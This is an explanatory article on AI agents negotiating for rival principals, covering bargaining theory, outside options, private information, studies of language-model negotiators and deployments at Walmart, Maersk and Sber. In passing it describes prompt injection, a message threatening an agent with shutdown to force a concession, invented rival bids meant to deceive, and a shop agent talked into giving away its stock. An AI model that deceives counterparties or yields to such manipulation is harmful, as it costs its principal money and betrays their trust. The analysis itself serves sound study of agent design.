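# Negotiation by AI agents for rival principals: manipulation, threats and agreements that hold

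## What it means for an AI agent to negotiate for someone

In automated negotiation, software makes the offers and can agree to terms. Recent versions run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so they can bargain in ordinary language over almost anything words can describe. Retailers, shipping lines and telecom companies already use negotiating software with their suppliers, and in 2026 a few firms began letting their software bargain directly with another firm's.

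The *principal* is the person, firm or state for whom a system negotiates, and the system is the *agent*. The *counterparty* is the other principal, that principal's agent, or both. Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" for human arrangements, such as a homeowner and an estate agent, where the worry is that the agent will put their commission ahead of the homeowner's interests. A language model earns no commission, but it can still misread its instructions, disclose what it should keep private, or give way to a message it should have resisted, and the principal bears the consequences.

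### From a language model to a negotiator

A language model on its own only continues text. Whoever deploys one as a negotiator adds instructions (what to obtain and how), private facts (what the goods cost, how urgent the need is), a channel for exchanging messages with the counterparty, and some authority to accept offers. Each time the counterparty sends a message, the software adds it to the record of the talks and the model writes a reply, which either continues the talks or ends them by accepting an offer or walking away.

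In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament between AI negotiating agents. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for the agents, combined each entry with standard text about the exercise (including a reminder that the agent could walk away), and had every agent negotiate with every other. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in the instructions the entrants had written.

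In the simplest design, the model receives the principal's instructions, the secret cost figure and the counterparty's messages as text in one sequence. This is why an agent can accidentally reveal a private number, and why prompt injection, in which a model mistakes outside text for instructions it should follow, is possible.

A principal can limit an agent's authority by writing "never sell below 60" into its instructions and trusting the model to comply, or by using ordinary code that blocks any acceptance below 60, whatever the model has written. Firms also differ in how much they delegate. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes an assisted stage, where the software drafts and flags but people negotiate; a semi-autonomous stage, where it adjusts prices within set limits and people make the critical decisions; and a fully autonomous stage, where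 it closes deals within guardrails. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for some cheap, frequently bought items without human approval.

### A part that costs 60 and is worth 100

Suppose a seller can make a machine part to order at a cost of 60, and a buyer values the part at 100. Neither has anyone else to trade with, and the usual terms are payment 90 days after delivery. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate.

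A principal's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. The seller's is a price of 60 and the buyer's is a price of 100. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The two gains always add up to 40, which is the *surplus*, and the price only determines how the seller and buyer split it.

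The seller's cost of 60 sets its reservation value only because the part is made to order. If the seller had already made the part and had no other customer for it, the 60 would already be spent, and the seller should accept any price above scrap value. A reservation value depends on what happens without a deal, so cost is a guide to it only when refusing the deal saves that cost.

A reservation value is also different from the limit in an agent's instructions. A cautious seller might tell its agent to refuse anything under 70. If the buyer's agent will go no higher than 68, the talks fail, although both principals would have gained from a sale at 68.

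### Four ways to come out badly

The table shows four poor outcomes from the seller's point of view, with an even split for comparison.

| Outcome | Terms | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 80, paid after 90 days | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Deal worse than none | 55, paid after 90 days | −5 | 45 | 40 |
| Bad share of the surplus | 62, paid after 90 days | 2 | 38 | 40 |
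| Missed deal | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasted value | 80 after 90 days, when 76 on delivery would suit both better | 20 | 20 | 40 of a possible 44 |

A deal worse than none is the easiest to recognise, because it can be checked against the principal's own reservation value. A seller with a reservation value of 60 who sells at 55 is 5 worse off than with no deal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts a much more lopsided case, in which journalists in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

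Calling a share bad also requires a benchmark. A price of 62 is better than no deal, so it passes a check against the reservation value. Calling it bad means claiming that a better agent, with the same facts and counterparty, would have got 75 or 80. An even split is only a convenient benchmark, because a side with better alternatives can expect more than half.

A missed deal occurs when the seller's agent holds out for 85, the buyer's agent holds out for 75, and both leave. If the part cost 110 to make, leaving would be correct. Missed deals are easy to overlook because an average over signed contracts leaves them out. If the part costs 60 to make, a tough selling agent that closes half its negotiations, always at 85, earns 25 per signed deal but 12.5 per negotiation. A milder agent that closes nine in ten, always at 75, earns 15 per signed deal but 13.5 per negotiation.

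In the tournament, Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents in the deals that closed, but they reached more deals and came out ahead overall in the scenarios with several issues to settle. One entrant told its agent, named "The Art of the Deal", that only winning mattered, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. But Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves.

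A deal can waste value only if there are at least two terms to trade. Suppose the seller borrows at a high rate, so that payment on delivery is worth 6 to the seller and costs the buyer 2. At a price of 76, paid on delivery, the seller gains 76 − 60 + 6 = 22 and the buyer gains 100 − 76 − 2 = 22. Both do better than at 80 with the usual delay. Negotiation scholars call this exchange of concessions across issues *log-rolling*. They call negotiations that allow it *integrative*, and those with only a price to divide *distributive*. A seller who judges its agent on price alone will rate the agent worse for this trade, since 76 is less than 80.

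### Hard bargaining, deception, manipulation and threats

None of these outcomes requires deception, manipulation or threats. The buyer's agent may get to 62 by *hard bargaining*, which means opening low, conceding slowly, keeping its limit private and being ready to leave. *Deception* is an attempt to make the other side believe something false. *Manipulation* gets an agent to accept terms by bypassing its principal's interests and the relevant evidence. A *threat* is a declared intention to harm the other side if it refuses, through an act the threatener would not otherwise choose. The boundaries between these tactics are less clear than the definitions make them look.

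Suppose the buyer's agent writes "70 is as high as I can go" when its principal has authorised 100. Experienced negotiators treat a sentence like that as a bargaining position and are not surprised by a later offer of 75, so it counts as hard bargaining, though only just. Writing "The board has capped this budget at 70" when no board has done so is deception, because it is a factual claim that the seller's agent might reasonably rely on.

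Now suppose the buyer's agent claims that a rival supplier has bid 65, when no rival exists. This is deception, but not by itself manipulation. A real bid of 65 would be an excellent reason for the seller to lower its price, so the seller's agent is weighing the right kind of evidence, even though the evidence is false. The claim becomes manipulation as well when the message also stops the agent from weighing the evidence, for instance by presenting the bid as a notice from the seller's own head office that the agent must apply without checking. A rule that the agent must verify rival bids deals with the plain lie, but not with a message that gets the agent to skip the rule.

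"65, or we buy elsewhere" is ordinary bargaining if the buyer would be better off elsewhere. "65, or you lose all our other orders" is harder to classify. It is a threat if those orders are profitable for the buyer, because cancelling them would hurt the buyer too and it would do so only to punish the seller. If the buyer was going to cut its list of suppliers anyway, the statement is a forecast. The seller's agent reads the same sentence in both cases and has to guess the buyer's incentives.

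The difference between a threat and manipulation depends on who would suffer. A believable threat against the seller gives the seller a real, if ugly, reason to concede, because its own interests are at stake. Suppose instead that the seller's agent receives the message "Accept 65, or I will report you as defective and your developer will shut you down." Carrying this out would harm the agent but leave the seller's profit unchanged, unless replacing the agent is expensive. The message is worded as a threat, but if it makes the agent concede, it does so through manipulation.

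### Walmart and Pactum

The commercial case with the longest published record is Walmart's use of software from Pactum. The software first negotiated with suppliers whose contracts were too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* gives the examples of office supplies and shopping carts, which Walmart buys for its own use rather than to sell.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how Walmart's chatbot negotiates with suppliers. Staff first choose the suppliers to approach and define acceptable trade-offs, such as a discount in return for earlier payment, or 60 days' written notice in place of a clause that lets Walmart end the contract at will. The human buyer then leaves the negotiation, and the chatbot presents alternatives to the supplier's human representative. Its results are deterministic, which rules out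 surprises. The system is more like a branching form than a language model improvising in prose, so its record is weak evidence about how language-model agents perform under pressure.

The published gains vary. Pactum's cofounder Rand told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's figures of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations and an average saving of 3%, with deals closing in days rather than weeks. MIT Sloan Management Review reports average savings of 7% to 10%, after Walmart had extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. These figures measure different things at different times, and some come from Pactum, the vendor. Large companies also used to offer small suppliers standard take-it-or-leave-it terms, so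 part of the gain may come from negotiating at all, whether or not an AI does it.

Suppliers seem to have liked negotiating with the chatbot. About 75% preferred it to a human in the report from Fox Business, and Pactum's *Capture savings* gives 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. In the surveys that MIT Sloan Management Review cites, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Suppliers also obtained earlier payment, better termination terms or room to grow, so Walmart's savings did not necessarily come at their expense. Some of the savings may be value that the old standard contracts wasted, as in the trade of 80 for 76 above.

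Other firms have followed. Maersk uses a chatbot mainly for inland transport, and Revilla and Saenz report that Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have negotiated maintenance and operations contracts with semi-autonomous systems. Pactum now has more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management, and has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell alone. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) stresses that these are working contracts with binding terms.

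### When the other side is an agent too

In the Walmart procedure, a person negotiates with the software. Deals with an agent on each side are newer and much rarer. The Russian bank Sber announced a cross-border deal of this kind on November 27, 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026). An agent for the fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tonnes of an ore-processing reagent from an Indian supplier's agent. Chugueva's *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (2026) gives the value as over 30 million rupees, about $322,600.

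The buyer's agent ran on GigaNetwork, Sber's platform for deals between agents, and an Indian AI company built the seller's agent. The buyer's agent asked for a quote, and the two agents agreed on price, volume and delivery terms. Each agent acted within the authority its company had set, and bank identification and digital signatures showed each side whom the other represented. The announcement gives the quantity and value of the deal but not the opening offers or limits, so readers can't judge how well either agent bargained.

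Sber launched GigaNetwork in June with pilot purchases, including electrical components for PhosAgro, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *Сбер представил платформу для автономных сделок между ИИ-агентами компаний GigaNetwork* (2026). The bank is now adding it to a wider product for building company agents. More than 2,000 companies use that product, according to Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026), but that figure counts firms with access to the tool and is weak evidence of how many will let agents sign for them.

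Causa Prima, a startup founded in 2026, works on the narrower problem of payment terms, which buyers' and suppliers' agents negotiate on its platform. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes*, explains that the platform takes a cut whenever its agents agree on early payment. Like an estate agent on commission, it earns nothing when an agent sensibly refuses a deal.

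Agents for consumers are arriving too. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced a gateway and terms for AI assistants that shop for its customers, although shopping doesn't always involve haggling. In Project Deal, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, agents haggled as they bought and sold on behalf of employees.

Results from one setting carry over only partly to the other. When Vaccaro and colleagues had people negotiate against the tournament's agents, the humans' ratings of the experience correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54). Some tactics hardly transfer. For example, several of the tournament's agents complied when asked to list their best and final offer in confidence, a request that a person would probably dismiss.

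Research on AI agents negotiating for states relies mainly on simulation. Researchers have a language model play a government in a crisis game or a round of diplomacy, so the "principal" is a paragraph of instructions with no treasury or population at risk. Researchers can use these games to learn which moves a model tends to make when the stakes are described as war, but not how a government would limit an agent's authority or whether it would honour the agent's agreements.

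## Outside options: what each side gets without a deal

The even split at a price of 80 was only a convenient benchmark. Economists have several arguments for expecting 80, or some other price, and most of them start from what the seller and the buyer would get if talks failed. That pair of payoffs is the *disagreement point*. In the machine-part example, where neither side has anyone else to trade with, it is a gain of 0 for each. (A side can also arrange what happens without a deal so as to hurt the other, which turns the disagreement point into a threat.)

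### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from bargaining, given only the deals open to them and the disagreement point. He left out the offers and counteroffers. He also assumed that the two were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences, although real negotiators usually hide their reservation values. He then set conditions, or axioms, that the outcome should meet:

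- *Efficiency*: no other available deal is better for both sides.
- *Symmetry*: if the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: taking away deals that the two would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.
- *Scale invariance*: the units used for each side's gains make no difference.

The only rule that meets all four picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. For the machine part, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p). It is 15 × 25 = 375 at a price of 75 and peaks at 20 × 20 = 400 at a price of 80.

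To prove this, we can choose units so that the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of 1, written (1, 1). If another available deal had gains that added up to more than 2, a lottery between the two deals, weighted heavily towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the maximum. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains add up to at most 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only deals that were not chosen, so by independence (1, 1) is the solution there too.

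When the sides can pay each other money, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them at any price in the range, the product of their gains is highest when the gains are equal. Each side then gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is called *splitting the difference*. Without money, the gains can look unequal. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but we can't compare these numbers to tell who did better because each is on its own arbitrary scale.

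Critics have attacked independence more than any other axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with *monotonicity*. Under this axiom, a side should not end up worse off when the available deals improve for it, meaning that for any given amount the other side gets, the most this side could get is at least as high as before. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

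Without a price cap, Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution both set the price of the part at 80. Suppose a regulation caps the price at 84. Nash's solution is still 80, since the cap only rules out prices that the two sides would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution falls to 75, because it gives each side the same percentage of the most it could gain. The cap lowers the seller's maximum gain to 24 and leaves the buyer's at 40, so each gets 62.5% of its maximum, which is 15 for the seller and 25 for the buyer. The seller can object that 80 was already below the cap, and the buyer can reply that a side with less to gain should settle for less.

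### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling itself. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it makes the next proposal a round later. The talks can go on forever, but delay makes a gain worth less. A gain worth 1 today is worth only δ if it comes a round later, where δ is the side's *discount factor*. A patient side has a δ close to 1.

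To find the split, set the surplus to 1. Let x be the share side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share side 2 keeps when it proposes.

1. If side 2 refuses, it can get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y now. Side 1 therefore offers exactly that much: 1 − x = δ₂y.
2. By the same reasoning, when side 2 proposes it offers side 1 just enough: 1 − y = δ₁x.
3. Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

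*Information Bargaining* (2025) restates the theorem that this is the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium and that the sides agree on the first offer. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each side would want to carry out its plan at every point, which rules out empty threats. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that a party can call its offer final, but the other can ignore this unless the first party would rather walk away than continue.

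Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's is 0.9. If the seller makes the first offer, the seller's share is 0.1/(1 − 0.855), or about 69%, which is 27.6 of the 40 and gives a price of 87.6. If the buyer makes the first offer, the price is 86.2. Making the first offer raises the seller's price by only 1.4 here, and most of the seller's advantage comes from being more patient. With equal patience and very short rounds, the price approaches 80.

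Rubinstein's model therefore supports Nash's solution by a different route. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found the same convergence when the sides are driven to agree by fear of a breakdown rather than by impatience. In that version, each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse for good, and the disagreement point is what each side gets if they do.

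### What patience means for software

An AI agent does not get tired and can complete a round of offers in seconds. Delay harms its principal, and the harm depends on calendar time. Suppose the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9 apply per day rather than per round. If the agents exchange offers every few seconds, who opens hardly matters, and the price settles at about 86.9. The seller still benefits from being more patient, because each day of delay reduces the value of a deal about twice as much for the buyer, however fast the agents exchange offers.

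The theory is also less reliable when talks are very fast. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that if the parties must divide a dollar into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They thought such cases unusual, but two agents that trade offers every second have discount factors far closer to 1 than that. Rubinstein also studied a version in which each side pays a fixed cost per round, and the side with the lower cost gets almost everything. A tenth of a cent's difference in computing fees could then decide who gets almost all of the 40, which no sensible principal would plan on. When delay matters this little to both sides, something other than patience has to determine the price.

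A deadline can favor either side, depending on who makes the last offer that the other still has time to accept. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 100 for a part, the seller will accept as little as 60, and the buyer has no use for the part after Friday. Without a deal by then, the buyer goes without the part and the seller loses the sale. If the seller's agent makes the last offer, the buyer's agent must choose between a price just under 100 and nothing, so two agents that both foresee this should expect a price near 100 from the start. If the buyer's agent makes the last offer, they should expect a price near 60. Rubinstein's reasoning about patience fits a different case well, in which the buyer's production line is already idle and the buyer loses money every day while the seller does not.

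The principal can also tell its agent how patient to be, and this need not match the real cost of delay. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, call the instruction strategic patience and the real cost economic patience. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language-model agents. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the two sides' discount factors explained only about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share, though this was 90% of what the study's four factors explained together. In the main experiments, Liang and Xu also told both agents both sides' discount factors, whereas a principal that privately tells its agent to be patient cannot count on the counterparty believing it.

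Patience seems to help human negotiators too. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### When the buyer can go elsewhere

Now suppose the buyer can get an identical part from another supplier for 75. An alternative like this, which a side can take only by leaving the talks, is an *outside option*. Negotiators call a side's best outside option its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, defines BATNA as the highest value a party can get from its outside options. With the other supplier available, the buyer's reservation value drops from 100 to 75, and the zone of possible agreement shrinks to between 60 and 75. Theorists disagree about where in that zone the price should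 fall.

The buyer would gain 25 by buying elsewhere. If that counts as its disagreement payoff, a deal with the original seller adds only 15 to what the buyer could get anyway. Splitting that 15 equally gives each side 7.5, so the price is 67.5.

Under the *outside-option principle*, an alternative matters only if it beats what the party would have got by bargaining without it. Without the other supplier, the buyer would have gained 20. The other supplier's offer is worth 25 to the buyer, so the seller has to match it by charging 75, but has no reason to go lower. The buyer's agent could threaten to leave unless the price drops to 67.5, but leaving would mean paying 75 elsewhere, which is no better than paying 75 here. If the other supplier charged 85, its offer would make no difference, because the buyer can already expect to pay 80 here.

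The two answers differ because they suit different kinds of alternative. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) gives the example of a house sale. The owner can keep living in the house while she bargains, which makes waiting easier and improves her terms. An offer from another buyer gives her nothing while she waits, because she gets that money only by ending the talks. The price of 67.5 for the machine part would be right only if the buyer received its 25 during the talks, perhaps because an old, worn part still partly works.

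In Wickelgren's stylised version of an Oklahoma court case, a miner has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both gain if the miner pays to be excused. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $19,000, but Wickelgren argues that the miner needs to offer only $8,000. Once the soil is back there is nothing left to negotiate, so the farmer's right to insist is an outside option. Under a contract to deliver coal every month, by contrast, deliveries continue during the talks and keep costing money to the side that wants to stop them, so splitting the difference is reasonable.

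By the same test, a supplier whose old contract stays in force during renewal talks has a disagreement payoff, and so do workers who draw strike pay. A buyer with a quote from another supplier has an outside option, as does a worker with another job offer. (With three or more parties, the alternative may be a coalition with someone else at the table.)

Experimental evidence supports the distinction. In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had students at the London School of Economics bargain with outside options, and the outside-option principle predicted their deals better than splitting the difference did. Theorists are less settled, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein found it worrying that a related model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten led to strikingly different conclusions.

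The principle also depends on when a party can leave, which matters for software. In the standard model a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to match the alternative. This is realistic at a market stall, where the seller can call out a better price as the buyer walks off. Avner Shaked studied the case where a party can leave as soon as its own offer is refused, as a trader on the telephone can. The model then has several equilibria, and in some of them a "final offer" is believable.

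An agent that can order from another supplier within a second of a refusal is in the same position as the telephone trader and might push the price below 75. If arranging the other purchase takes days, the seller has time to respond, and 75 is the better prediction.

### A rival bid that does not exist

Both methods depend on what the negotiators believe, so a false belief can change the price. Suppose the buyer has no other supplier, and the seller's agent falsely claims that another customer has bid 90 for the part. If the buyer's agent believes this, splitting the difference gives a price of 95, and the outside-option principle gives 90. The buyer gains 5 or 10 instead of 20, although the part's cost and value haven't changed.

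| What both agents act on | Price if they split the difference | Price under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| No alternatives | 80 | 80 |
| Buyer can get the part elsewhere for 85 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Buyer can get the part elsewhere for 75 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Seller has a rival bid of 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Seller has a rival bid of 90 | 95 | 90 |

Under the outside-option principle, an invented bid raises the price only if it exceeds 80, so inventing a bid of 70 gains the seller nothing. But if the seller's agent invents a bid of 105, a buyer's agent that believes it will leave, and the seller will lose a sale that would have gained it 20.

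Before believing the seller's claim of a rival bid, the buyer's agent could ask whether the seller has to choose between the two customers. If the seller can make two parts as easily as one, it can sell to both, and the rival bid is no reason to charge this buyer more. The bid matters only if the seller has a single part or production slot to sell. And if the part fits only the buyer's own machine, probably no one else would want it.

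The terms need checking too, because a bid of 90 for a different specification, or with payment two years after delivery, may be worth less to the seller than 80 on the usual terms. The buyer's agent can ask for the bid in writing, with the bidder's name and an expiry date. On a platform with digital signatures, such as Sber's, the seller's agent could forward a signed copy. That would prove who made the bid, but a firm friendly to the seller could sign a bid it never meant to honour. A missing document does not prove that the seller lied, because an honest seller may have promised the bidder confidentiality.

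The buyer's agent can also keep its offer at 80 and invite the seller to accept the claimed rival bid of 90. A seller with a real bid will accept it, so this test suits only buyers who can accept losing the part. If the agent cannot check the claim, it should give it little weight, because a seller without a rival bid would also benefit from claiming to have one.

### How language-model agents compare

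In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) tested agents in nearly the same setting as the machine part. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over a single item. Each agent knew only its own limit and was told to be patient and aggressive. The researchers paired ten seller's costs with ten buyer's values, all between $1,000 and $1,900, and ran each of the 100 pairings ten times.

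When the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, the agents traded about 91.8% of the time. On average, prices were off the midpoint between cost and value by 8.7% of the gap between them. For the machine part, that would be about 3.5 above or below 80. When the cost exceeded the value, the agents still traded about 5% of the time, so one of them must have accepted a price that its instructions ruled out.

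Deng and colleagues then told both agents the seller's cost and the buyer's value, fixing the cost at $1,000 and raising the value as far as $2,900. Under Rubinstein's formula, the seller's share should stay the same as the surplus grows, and it roughly did at values of $2,000 and above. The seller, which always made the first offer, took about 78% of the surplus when both agents were told in the prompt that they were busy and wanted a quick deal, and about 63% when they were told to be patient.

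Solving the formula for the discount factors gives 0.28 and 0.59. If the 0.59 is taken literally, an agent told to be patient valued a gain one round later at 59% of the same gain now, and hardly any principal loses that much in a few seconds. The seller's high first price may have raised the final price, with impatience having little effect. The steady share is fair evidence for the formula, but the discount factors are meaningful only if the formula is right.

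In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program in the same trading game. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game. A player who refused every trade kept its starting chips, so the disagreement point was a gain of 0.

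The researchers replayed the games from the people's starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a running estimate of what chips are worth to the others and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the three-colour games, GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and people achieved 59%. Across all the games, Gemini agents achieved 42% to 45% and Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

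Every group contained only one kind of player, so whatever a language model gave away went to another copy of itself and still counted towards the group's total. Giving away as much to a tougher counterparty would cost its principal money. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may give away less.

Newer models still settle closer to an even split than theory predicts. Liang and Xu tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in theory. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with about 91%. The agents also took almost three rounds to agree, where theory predicted between one and two. People also tend to settle near the middle. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators with a zone of agreement from $225,000 to $235,000 reliably settled around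 $230,000.

Liang and Xu set outside options to zero, and Deng and colleagues' agents also got nothing if they left. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a language-model agent would treat another supplier's offer of 75 as a price to match or as a new starting point for splitting the difference.

An agent that strictly follows bargaining theory can do badly against counterparties that do not. For *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a rule-based program in the GLEE Competition, where agents divide a shrinking pot with people, language models and the organisers' own programs. From the program's games, they estimated the smallest share its opponents would accept. When the program's discount factor was 0.95, an opponent that lost nothing by waiting would typically accept no less than 51% or 52% of the pot, and an opponent with a discount factor of 0.8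 would typically accept no less than 28%. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes no time limit, would give those opponents 100% and 17%.

Srivastava and Aqlan also replayed thousands of games with altered versions of the program. A version that followed the equilibrium alone scored about 25 percentile points below the full program, although most of that gap depends on a model of how opponents would have responded. The full program used the theory to limit its demands and to judge which offers to accept, but based its targets on what earlier players had received.

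## Private information and how agents give it away

Unlike the bargainers in Nash's model, real ones usually don't know each other's limits, and information that only one side has is often worth money. Giving such information to a language-model agent is risky because the agent spends its time talking to the one party that could profit from it.

### What a hidden limit is worth

Suppose the seller of the machine part has a cost of 60 and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller thinks the buyer's reservation value is 100 with probability 0.4 and 80 with probability 0.6. Asking 100 would earn the seller 40 with probability 0.4, or 16 on average. Asking 80 would earn 20 every time, so the seller asks 80, and a buyer who would have paid 100 gains 20.

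If the buyer's agent reveals that the buyer would pay up to 100, the seller asks for 100 and the buyer gains nothing. The surplus is 40 either way, so the disclosure only moves 20 from the buyer to the seller.

A hint can cost the buyer as much as revealing its limit. The seller does better by asking 100 as soon as it thinks the buyer's limit is more likely than not to be 100. If the buyer's agent mentions an idle production line, and the seller's estimate of that probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the seller raises its price by 20.

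If the buyer's limit really is 80, the same hint leads the seller to ask 100, the buyer leaves, and a surplus of 20 is lost. An agent that could prove its limit was 80 could still make the deal, but saying so doesn't help, because an agent with a limit of 100 would say the same thing.

### Why secrecy costs deals

Better rules might seem to solve this, perhaps with a mediator who hears both figures in confidence. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no rules can. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object, under these conditions:

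- Each side knows its own figure (the seller's cost or the buyer's value) but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two figures are independent.
- Each figure can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal would benefit both.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay away if it expects to lose, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

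Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade in exactly those cases where the value exceeds the cost. The result covers haggling, sealed bids and mediation. A mediator could ask both sides for their true figures and play the strategies they would have used in any procedure, so it is enough to study mediators to whom both sides report honestly. Economists call this the revelation principle.

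*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that shows why the mediator loses money. To make honesty the buyer's best policy, the mediator can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost whenever the buyer's reported value is higher. The buyer then can't lower the price by understating its value. For the same reason, the mediator pays the seller the buyer's reported value. In the machine part example, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100. Each gains 40, but the deal creates a surplus of only 40 in total, so the mediator loses 40. It could charge entry fees, but a fee higher than the lowest-value buyer or highest-cost seller expects to gain would drive that party away. When the ranges of possible values and costs overlap, the fees it can charge never cover the loss.

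Efficient trade is sometimes possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If both sides know that the cost is at most 70 and the value at least 80, they can trade at 75 every time and reveal nothing. A fixed price can also work when the cost and value can take only isolated values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the cost is 1 or 4, the value is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces a trade exactly when one is worthwhile. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the two figures are correlated, and that uncertainty about the other side's patience does not by itself rule it out. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market, so it is greatest for a pair like the machine-part buyer and seller, who have nobody else to trade with.

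### How much secrecy costs

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple procedure in which the loss can be calculated. The buyer and seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 25 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 8⅓. The bid reaches the asking price only when *v* − *c* is at least 25. A seller with a cost of 60 asks 65. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 70. A buyer with a value of 80 bids about 61.7, so there is no deal, even though a trade would have created a surplus of 20.

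To find the average loss, we rescale the figures to run from 0 to 1. A positive gap *d* between value and cost then has density 1 − *d*.

1. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.
2. Only gaps of at least 1/4 lead to a trade, so the actual average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.
3. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, or about 84%.

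About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average for figures like these. To secure every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy of 1/6, which equals the entire gain from those deals.

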